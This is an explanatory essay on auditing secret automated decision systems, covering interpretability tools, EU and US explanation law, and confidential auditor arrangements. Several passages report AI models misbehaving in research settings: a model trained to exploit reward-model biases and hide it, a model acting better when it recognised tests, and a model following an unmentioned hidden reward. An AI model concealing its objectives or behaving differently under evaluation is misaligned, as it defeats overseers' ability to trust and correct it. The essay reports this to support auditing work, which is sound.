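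Karvonen and Marks adjusted for how much each activation normally varies, then applied this edit to the four open-weight models, neutralising race and gender at every layer and every word. They had derived the directions from short invented scenarios, not from the résumés, so the test also showed whether the directions applied to new material. The gaps in interview rates fell to under one percentage point in most cases and were below 2.5 points in all.

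The edit had side effects. The middle column below gives scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the last column gives the average interview rate with the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU score before and after | Interview rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
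| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate rose by 13.5 points after the edit, more than the largest average gap in the study. For this model, it is hard to accept Karvonen and Marks's explanation that the changes in interview rates come mainly from correcting bias. The edit probably affected other parts of the assessment too, so an auditor should not assume that race or gender was a reason for every decision it reverses. To check, the auditor can make a change of the same size in a random direction and count how many decisions flip.

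The intervention also helped explain a bias that paired tests alone could not. In another experiment, the researchers removed the identifying details from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. Neutralising the race direction, which the researchers had derived without using any colleges, greatly reduced the gap. This is good evidence that the models were using college as a proxy for race, rather than for prestige or location, although a direction labelled "race" may carry related information too.

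### Looking for an unknown objective

Probes and edits work best when the auditor knows what to look for. To study the harder case, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective, then challenged teams of researchers who didn't know the objective to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

In the first stage of training, the model learned from invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to the paper, for example, reward models gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases in its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, a team had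 to discover that exploiting these biases was the common cause of the model's odd habits, not just find some of the habits.

Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed. The successful teams combined methods including searches of the training data, conversations designed to expose the model's habits, and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into thousands of recurring patterns, which researchers label by looking at the texts that trigger them. If a pattern is active during a strange answer, the auditor can search for training documents that trigger the same pattern.

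The successful teams in the game had both the weights and the data, so the results showed that access beyond conversation was valuable, but not which kind mattered most. An operator might be willing to provide only one. Later work on the same model separated the two, using a newer way to read activations.

### Translating activations into text

A probe gives a single number for one question. *LatentQA* describes a more flexible approach, in which a language model learns to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a wider range of tasks and found that they matched or outperformed the best existing methods on several auditing tests. Each oracle is a modified copy of the audited model. It receives the activations and a question, such as whether the applicant's district affected the assessment,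 and it learns from examples whose answers researchers know.

An oracle's failure to mention a topic is weak evidence that the activation contains no information about it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes the information in an activation from what the oracle can put into words. The question can also lead the oracle to guess. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) found that rewording a question shifted scores by as much as 10%, and that its oracles sometimes confidently made up explanations.

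Their own method needs no question. One language model converts an activation into a short text, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plainer account of the method, explains why: nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the researchers judge a text by how well it allows the original numbers to be recovered. If *h* is the activation, *z* the text and *R*(*z*) the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

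‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. As *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes, both models start from copies of the audited model and first practise on explanations written by another language model. Without that practice, the texts could degenerate into gibberish that only the second model could decode. The finished versions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, so the texts still leave out a good deal.

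Researchers can also use the second model to test whether the reason given in an explanation affected the output. In one experiment, hidden instructions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 would earn a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the texts derived from its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those texts, used the second model to convert both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. This confirmed that the unmentioned reward had influenced Claude's answers.

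The confirmation matters because the explanations contain many errors. For a passage about a Korean dynasty, for instance, they named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that further training does not reduce the rate of such false claims. General themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations for several neighbouring words. In the invented lender's case, repeated references to a poor district would give the auditor a good lead, while a single reference to "a default rate of 9%" would be worth much less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure these error rates only for claims about what the model had read, not for claims about how it was reasoning.

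They also had AI agents audit the model from the hidden-objectives game. Agents that could only converse with the model and read translations of its activations sometimes identified the hidden objective without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Translations from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, but those from two-thirds of the way through did not, so the result depended on where the researchers looked. The translator began as a copy of the audited model, so building it required access to the model's weights.

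Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to explain fully how a network's parts produce its behaviour. Lindsey writes that the team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on finding out what drove a model's decisions. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used translated activations to generate hypotheses, then checked them with other methods. This practice also makes sense for audits of automated decisions. Auditors can use translated activations to choose which factors to test, but they should base any finding against the operator on the test results.

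### What an operator could report

An operator that holds the weights can make all of these measurements itself and give an auditor only the results. AI developers already examine their own models this way. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's standard tests. Anthropic suspected that the model was recognising the tests, so it subtracted the direction associated with being tested. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The public learned these figures without receiving the weights or the direction.

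The invented lender could report the following:

| Measurement | What the lender would report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | How many hints changed a decision, and how many of those the reasoning acknowledged | A lenient judge raises the rate |
| Probe | How accurately the activations predict gender or ethnicity on new applications | The network may not use the information, or may hold it at another layer |
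| Edited activations | Decisions before and after the edit, and after a random edit of the same size | The direction may carry other information |
| Translated activations | Texts for a set of decisions, with the layer and words they came from | The texts contain false claims, and the lender could leave out damaging ones |

The auditor can limit some of these weaknesses by choosing the test applications, the layers and the judging standard before the lender runs anything. The planted-hint test doesn't require activations, so the auditor can run it directly if the lender's system returns its written reasoning.

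Some results reveal more confidential information than others. A probe's accuracy or the number of decisions an edit reverses discloses almost nothing a competitor could use. Translated activations are riskier because they can reveal instructions or training material. In the hidden-objectives experiment, some translations named the fictional Oxford study. The lender might therefore want to withhold parts of the translations, which would make it harder for the auditor to know whether the lender had removed trade secrets or evidence.

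Many lenders and employers also rent their language models from a developer and never see the activations. Karvonen and Marks found the same bias in commercial models as in open-weight ones, but could edit only the open-weight models because they had no access to the commercial models' activations. When a lender rents its model, the developer would have to run the measurements on the lender's prompts and applications. The auditor would then depend on both companies to report truthfully which model they tested and what they found.

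## What the law makes operators explain and what they may keep secret

An operator has little reason to volunteer measurements that might reveal an improper ground for a decision, so what an applicant or auditor learns depends heavily on the law. Laws differ in who receives the reasons, how detailed those reasons are, and who can check them.

| Legal regime | Who receives information | How much detail | Who can check it |
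|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | The person affected | How the operator used their data to reach the result | A data protection authority or court |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Article 86 names nobody |
| EU AI Act, Article 74 | The regulator | Documents and datasets, with source code as a last resort | The regulator |
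| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Regulators and approved researchers | Data for both, and an explanation of the algorithms for regulators | Regulators, and researchers in part |
| US credit law | The applicant | The principal reasons, usually no more than four | Regulators, or a court if the applicant sues |
| Human rights law, in a Dutch case about the fraud detection system SyRI | Nobody | None | Nobody, which is why the system's legal basis failed |
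| Transparency law, in a Spanish case about the energy discount program BOSCO | The organisation that asked | The source code | Anyone with the code who can read it |

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on the conflict between explanation and secrecy in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) rated her as insufficiently creditworthy.

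The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Austria's data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK this information. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had, which was mainly that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had broken the law because CK could not tell from what it had disclosed how it had arrived at her score, and because it had not properly explained why it couldn't say more.

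That decision became final, but D&B gave CK nothing further. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had done enough. CK then turned to the Vienna Administrative Court. The court noticed that the information D&B had given her, including a score, suggested very good credit, yet she had been refused on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. D&B's explanation therefore might not have described the real decision.

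The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that D&B had to give CK at least:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula that produced the score
- the value that D&B assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. The invented lender's applicant would learn that the lender adds up points, that she got 27, 18, 4 and 6, and where the bands for each answer begin and end. If the list of other people's scores included the data behind them, a competitor could use it to rebuild most of the points table.

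The Vienna court referred six questions to the CJEU. It asked what makes information "meaningful", and whether the information must be enough for someone to contest the decision effectively and check that the explanation is true. It also asked what should happen when the explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data. It raised the possibility of showing the protected material only to a court or authority, which would check both the claim of secrecy and the accuracy of the explanation. Finally, it asked about an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to their data when doing so would reveal a trade secret.

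### What the court decided

The CJEU held that an operator must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data, so a plausible justification that played no part in the decision is not enough. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the person must be able to tell which of their data the system used. Operators can't avoid this duty by pointing to the complexity of their systems. If the Vienna court confirmed that the real assessment differed from the "equal weighting" result, D&B would have to explain the difference.

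An operator cannot meet its duty to explain a decision by handing over the algorithm, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible. This protects applicants from getting a page of weights instead of an explanation, but it also means they have no automatic right to those weights, which their own expert could have used to check the operator's explanation.

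An operator that claims secrecy must give the allegedly protected information to the competent authority or court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see, which can be all or part of the information.

A country cannot fix the result in advance, because the balance depends on the case. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow a provision like Austria's, which as a rule denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

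The ruling gives applicants a right to a true explanation but is less clear about who must verify it. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority or court that receives the secrets should also verify the explanation, but the CJEU addressed only the weighing of interests in its answer. The GDPR gives data protection authorities access to all the information they need for their work and binds their staff to secrecy. An authority with the invented lender's points table could recalculate the applicant's 55 points in a minute. For a neural network, it would need the skills and computing power to run the kinds of tests that AI developers run on their own models.

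### How a true explanation can omit a ground

The CJEU suggested that an operator might satisfy its duty by telling people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the invented lender's applicant, who was five points short, could learn that five more points for her debts would have got her the loan. She would then know to pay down her debts before applying again.

But five more points for her income or for her postcode would also have got her the loan. A lender that wanted to hide its use of postcodes could mention only her debts. Everything it told her would be true, and she would have no reason to suspect that her address had mattered.

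If the lender had to report every change that would have reversed the decision on its own, the report would include the postcode but still omit her time at her address, which could have reversed the decision only in combination with another change. Such explanations share the limits of black-box tests, and the operator also chooses which tests to report. An authority can take away that choice by selecting the changes itself and having the operator test them.

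### What the AI Act lets regulators see

The EU's AI Act gives regulators material that applicants don't receive. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness and many used in hiring and public benefits. For a regulated lender, the responsible regulator is normally the national financial supervisor.

Under *Article 74*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the supervisor can demand full access to a system's documentation and to the datasets used to train, validate and test it, as far as its tasks require. The developer must provide this access, if appropriate through a remote connection. For source code, the supervisor has to make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

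- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- It has exhausted the tests and checks that are possible with the data and documentation, or they have proved insufficient.

The supervisor must treat everything it obtains as confidential.

The Act thus puts outside-the-box access, to documents and training data, first and access to code last. This order limits the exposure of secrets, but it gives auditors the weaker evidence about reasons first, because neither documents nor training data show how the finished model uses a postcode.

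Article 74 also doesn't mention a model's weights. A neural network's source code may be a few hundred lines that could run many models with different weights. A supervisor could argue that the weights count as part of the code or documentation, but a lender could dispute this. Annex VII of the Act lets the bodies that certify some high-risk systems access trained models and their parameters, under similar last-resort conditions. But developers of credit systems normally assess their own compliance, so no such body would examine the invented lender's model. The supervisor might have more success using its general powers over products, which include access to embedded software.

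Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, equality bodies such as the Finnish ombudsman that investigated Svea Ekonomi must ask the same supervisor for the documentation that the Act requires. They keep any powers they have under other laws to question an operator directly.

The amended Act gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, broader powers over systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can inspect a company's premises, question its staff, bring in outside experts, and order the company to explain its system and give access to it. If a company obstructs the office, it can be fined up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. These rules could cover a hiring tool sold by the company that developed its language model. Financial supervisors remain responsible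 for systems that financial institutions provide in connection with their services.

*Article 86* gives the person affected a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The operator must give this explanation even if a human made the decision using the system's output. The right could therefore help the invented lender's applicant if the loan officer's review, which upheld her refusal, took her case outside the GDPR's rules on purely automated decisions. It applies only where no other EU law already provides it. Article 86 has no procedure for settling secrecy claims and no means of checking the explanation.

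### When the AI Act's powers take effect

Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed the core rules on high-risk systems. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the list includes credit assessment.

Articles 74 and 86 have not been postponed, but both depend on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. An applicant or supervisor can therefore probably do little with either article against a lender before December 2027. This is almost certain for source code, because the first condition refers to requirements that don't apply yet.

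A lender may stay outside the high-risk rules even after that date, because the rules will cover systems already in service only if their design changes significantly from then on. If the invented lender kept its model unchanged in 2028, its supervisor might have no access under the Act. Replacing the points table with a language model would surely count as a significant change, but adjusting the pass mark probably would not. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

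The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also reports that several member states had yet to appoint the authorities that will supervise certain AI systems. As of December 2026, the GDPR, as the CJEU interpreted it in CK's case, is therefore an EU applicant's main way to learn the reasons for an automated refusal.

### Access to the algorithms of large platforms

The Digital Services Act already applies in full. Its Article 40 covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it doesn't affect the invented lender. On a reasoned request, these companies must give the European Commission or the national coordinator the data needed to check compliance. They must also explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms, including those that recommend content.

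The regulators must take trade secrets into account when they use this material, but a company can't refuse them access merely because the material is secret. A regulator with both the explanation and the data can compare them, so giving a regulator a false explanation is riskier for a company than giving one to a single user.

Approved researchers can also request data to study systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. The detailed rules have applied since 29 October 2025. A platform has 15 days to object that a request would seriously endanger its trade secrets or security, and must then propose another way to provide the data.

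Article 40 is designed for examining whole systems, not for explaining individual decisions to users. When a platform removes a user's post, Article 17 requires the platform to give the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means to make the decision.

### Principal reasons for refusing credit in the US

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, give applicants who are refused credit a right to the specific principal reasons. The lender must either include the reasons in its notice or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the pass mark or didn't meet internal standards isn't enough, so a lender would not comply by giving only the score and the pass mark, or by saying that its model is a trade secret.

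According to the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The commentary sets no number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

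The commentary accepts several methods of picking the reasons from a scoring system. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or compare the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose the typical points in the invented lender's table are the averages for all applicants, and people who just pass average 31, 19, 6 and 4.

| Factor | Her points | Points below the average applicant | Points below those who just pass |
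|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 27 | 3 | 4 |
| Debts | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| Postcode | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Time at address | 6 | None | None |

The applicant's postcode ranks first among the reasons under the first method and second, after income, under the other. If the lender gave two reasons, it would have to name the postcode under either method. This is an advantage over an explanation that need only mention one change that would have helped. But the applicant still wouldn't learn whether her postcode had stood in for her ethnicity.

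A lender that uses a complex model may not know which factors mattered most in a decision. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that they may not use an algorithm so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. It also warned that many explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. In a second circular, in 2023, it told lenders not to tick the nearest item on a sample form if that item didn't reflect the real reason.

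The CFPB withdrew both circulars and 65 other documents on 12 May 2025 in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that, in the notice, the agency didn't dispute the content of any of them. The agency cited a general policy against issuing guidance and said it would consider reinstating some of the documents. The first circular is still on the agency's *Withdrawn Guidance* list.

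The withdrawal did not change the act or Regulation B, neither of which exempts complex models, but it removed the clearest official statement that lenders must not use a model they cannot explain. Applicants can do little to check the reasons they receive. Regulators can examine a lender's records, and an applicant who sues may obtain evidence about the model, but nobody routinely compares each notice with the calculation behind it.

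### A secret fraud model and a public benefits program

Public bodies can't rely on commercial competition to justify secrecy as a lender can, but they have raised other objections to disclosure. The Dutch government used SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to combine records from different agencies and flag people for possible benefit or tax fraud. It kept the risk indicators and the model secret, arguing that people could otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection.

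Civil society groups and two individuals sued over SyRI, and a trade union federation joined them. In *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The court could not conclude that the intrusion was always proportionate, because it had no insight into the indicators and the model, and no other safeguards made up for this. It declared that the legislation had no binding effect but did not order the government to release the model, so the people SyRI had flagged still did not know why.

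BOSCO is a Spanish government program that tells electricity suppliers whether an applicant qualifies for a discount as a vulnerable consumer. In 2018, Civio, a transparency foundation, asked for the program's technical documents and source code. The national transparency council granted access to the specification, the test results and other documents that would show how the program worked, but not to the code.

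Two courts upheld the refusal. The second, the National High Court, held that intellectual property law protects code owned by the state, and that this was enough to decide the case. It also relied on a report by a senior government IT official, who warned that attackers could study the code for unknown flaws and might then reach linked records on people's income, disabilities or experience of gender violence. The court accepted the government's argument that BOSCO is only a tool and that judges can still review each decision it helps produce. Reviewing individual decisions is a weak safeguard against systematic errors, because someone contesting one refusal may never discover that the program misapplies a rule to everyone in the same position.

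On 11 September 2025, the Supreme Court reversed this result in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025). After weighing the competing interests, it ruled that the government must provide the source code. It described access to public information as a constitutional right that individuals can enforce against the authorities. Civio (2025) reports that the court refused to treat either national security or intellectual property as an absolute barrier. As a fallback, Civio had asked to see only the part of the code that makes the decision, to compare its conditions with those in the law.

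Disclosure is easier to defend for BOSCO than for SyRI. The conditions for BOSCO's discount are already public, so reading them in the code would hardly help anyone cheat. SyRI was meant to find people who were hiding something, and some of its indicators might have stopped working if everyone knew them. The Dutch ruling allowed for this by leaving open the possibility of other safeguards, such as independent review of a model that stays secret.

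*El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026), a law article that starts from the BOSCO ruling, argues that algorithms used by public authorities should be as transparent as regulations, because both determine decisions in advance. The comparison works well for a program like BOSCO, which applies written conditions, but source code alone would reveal far less about a learned model. Even with BOSCO, the code can't show what income figure the tax agency supplied for a particular applicant, and readers have to trust that the government runs the version it released.

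## Inspection by trusted auditors under confidentiality

Anyone who examines a secret model could leak it, even when a court or regulator has the right to see it. Operators therefore tend to prefer to let a few auditors inspect the model under a promise of confidentiality rather than hand it over. Everyone else has to rely on the auditors' report. Its value depends on what the auditors could see and test, and on who decided what they could publish.

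### Four ways to look at a secret model

The table lists four arrangements that the invented lender could offer an auditor, roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Arrangement | What the auditor sees | What leaves the lender | Who controls redaction | What it can establish about the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query interface with internal values | Decisions, scores and some internal values | Everything the interface returns | The lender, by choosing what the interface returns | How far a different postcode changes the score |
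| Supervised session | Files and calculations that staff open on request | Notes that staff have approved | The lender, by checking the notes | How many points the postcode earned that day |
| Secure research environment | The whole model, and the auditor's own tests on it | Approved results | The lender, or a neutral person both sides accept | Whether some step inside the model acts as a proxy and affects refusals |
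| Resident evaluator | The model, internal documents and staff, over weeks or months | A report | The lender, within limits set by contract | Also why staff added the postcode, and whether daily practice follows the manual |

With a query interface, the auditor works remotely. One query would show that the refused applicant has 55 points, and another that she would have 63 with a typical postcode. The auditor could also see the small effect of how long she has lived at her address, which tests that return only the decision would miss.

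Scores can reveal a model. Because each score from the points table is a sum of the points for each answer, an auditor could predict the scores of all 20.6 billion possible applications after submitting 10,450. The auditor would submit one starting application, then one more for each other value that an answer can take. At 1,000 applications a second, this would take less than 11 seconds.

Neural networks can leak their weights in a similar way. If an interface returned an activation of 2 and a value of 6 for the product of that activation and a weight, the auditor would know that the weight is 3. Casper and colleagues therefore argue that withholding the weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep a model secret. Sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to do much harm, while other internal values might allow someone to reconstruct all the weights. They suggest letting the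 developer object to a particular request and have someone rule on the objection.

Casper and colleagues call an interface "de facto white-box" if it lets auditors run any analysis they like on the model without being able to copy its weights. In principle, such an interface would support every white-box technique they list, but they say that designing one that is flexible, thorough and secure is an open research problem. They also mention a proposal to give auditors complete access to a mock model and mock data. The auditors would develop their tests on these, then submit the tests to run on the real system.

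In a supervised session, the auditor visits the lender's office and watches while staff open files and run calculations. This is enough to answer a precise question, such as which pass mark applied on the day of the refusal. It is a poor way to search for something unknown, because the auditor sees only what they think to ask for, and their requests show the staff what they suspect.

A secure research environment is a set of computers, usually on the operator's premises, where auditors can run their own programs on the full model but cannot take files away. The auditor could search the lender's model for proxies, train probes or edit activations. Casper and colleagues cite the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. The arrangement is weakest where results are checked before they leave the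 environment. A lender that reviews them itself could withhold a damaging result by calling it a trade secret, so a neutral reviewer is preferable.

A resident evaluator works inside the company with access like an employee's, and can find documents that nobody thought to offer. The order of the four arrangements is approximate, since a good interface may allow far more testing than a short supervised visit.

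### The case for going beyond queries

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways than direct source code access to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They argue that an auditor who understands the computation can also gather evidence that a failure does not exist.

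An auditor might want to check whether a chatbot flatters users by agreeing with their politics. To show that it doesn't, black-box tests can only collect conversations in which it didn't. If the auditor also finds that no classifier can tell from the chatbot's internal values whether a user has revealed conservative or liberal views, there is a stronger case that the chatbot does not adapt to those views, though a classifier's failure is never conclusive.

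White-box access also speeds up the search for unusual applications that make the model fail. An auditor can calculate, for all the inputs at once, how a tiny change in each would raise or lower the score. A program can then follow this gradient to find the failures. With only queries, the auditor has to estimate the gradient by changing the inputs and comparing the results.

Outside-the-box access helps the auditor decide what to examine. If the invented lender's training records came mostly from one city, the auditor would know to test applicants from elsewhere. Internal test results would show whether staff had noticed the effect of postcodes and what they did next. Casper and colleagues expect developers to take fewer risks if they know an auditor will read such records.

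Not every audit needs confidential inspection. The results of Goyal and colleagues suggest that a regulator enforcing a rule about outcomes might do better to ask for more data.

Casper and colleagues use financial auditing as a model for legal safeguards. Accountants are trained to handle confidential information and sign contracts with non-disclosure clauses, and the terms of each engagement specify what the client expects them to keep secret. In the United States, a public board sets common standards for auditors, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues think similar rules could reduce the risk of leaks from AI audits to about that of leaks by a developer's own employees. Employees may even pose the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. But a company can dismiss an employee who breaks the rules, and Casper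 and colleagues are unsure whether it could enforce them as firmly on visiting auditors without outside legal backing.

### The data that auditors receive

Operators often share records of past decisions instead of the model, and they may first remove or alter details to protect privacy. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) tested how this affects audits by simulating them on two models, one predicting whether people would reoffend and the other predicting healthcare coverage. The simulated auditor had one of the simplest tasks in the field, estimating how the model's results differed between groups. It received aggregate statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them.

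Common ways of minimising and anonymising individual records in some cases increased the auditor's errors so much that the assessments became unreliable. Small samples are one problem. Suppose a lender approves 60% of a majority group and 52% of a minority, but gives the auditor only 1,000 records, 50 of them from the minority. Even if the auditor measured the eight-point gap correctly, the margin of error would be about 14 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

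Statistical methods of protecting privacy have different weaknesses. Differential privacy adds random noise to a result so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record contributed to it. This works well for totals, because one person changes the number of approvals by at most one, which a little noise can hide. Synthetic data consists of artificial records that imitate real ones. It can lose unusual cases, which Zaccour and colleagues note are more likely to come from minorities.

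Even accurate totals are of little use in auditing the reasons for decisions, because the auditor cannot change one applicant's postcode in a total and recalculate her score. Anonymising individual records can also remove evidence. A full postcode helps to identify people, so a lender protecting their privacy might well shorten or delete it, even though it is the suspected reason for the decisions. The auditor would do better to examine complete records in a secure environment than to take anonymised ones away.

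Poor data also makes an audit easier to dispute. When the news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, its developer and some academics disputed the methods. Zaccour and colleagues blame such disputes largely on limited access. They also warn that an operator can hand over low-quality data, take credit for its openness and keep disparities hidden.

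### Different information for different audiences

In *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) propose varying disclosure by audience, for example by publishing error rates while revealing code only to regulators. They regard operators as agents who make decisions on the public's behalf but also have interests of their own. An operator that claims trade secrecy may be sincere, or may be hiding a careless or self-serving design, so they would treat the claim as open to rebuttal.

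The proposal uses an operator's error profile, the pattern of its different kinds of mistake, to decide when the operator must disclose more. Suppose the invented lender wrongly refuses 5% of reliable borrowers in one group and 15% in another. A competitor would learn nothing useful about the points table from those two published figures. The difference between them would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the lender would have to rebut. A large imbalance between wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals could have the same effect.

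The proposal makes good use of information that is easy to disclose, but error rates are hard to obtain in lending. The lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate how many refusals were wrong, perhaps by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally turn down. Similar error rates across groups also don't prove that the grounds for decisions are proper, because an improper ground can help some members of a group and harm others. Regulators would therefore need the power to inspect the code even when the published figures look good.

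### METR's desks at Anthropic

AI developers have come closer than any other companies to having a resident evaluator of the kind described here. These evaluators study the risks of advanced models rather than decisions about individual people, but a lender and its auditor would have to settle similar terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The six evaluators received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. METR sees that material and publishes its conclusions. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but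 cannot veto the reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

An earlier review had weaker terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review, though it made no redactions.

METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

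METR published the result in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The contract let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but it also let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much of the argument rests on evidence they can't check.

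The access also allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic. After reading a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment. Pip White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity may justify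 not publishing material but does not prevent a company from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. This distinction is reasonable and applies equally to a lender that cites its competitors as a reason not to show a regulator its model.

### Four assessors and a six-day inquiry at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which all study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope. The company's protocols cover a secure on-site environment, a way to resolve disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

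The scope of these inspections varies widely. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them under control. Apollo also obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

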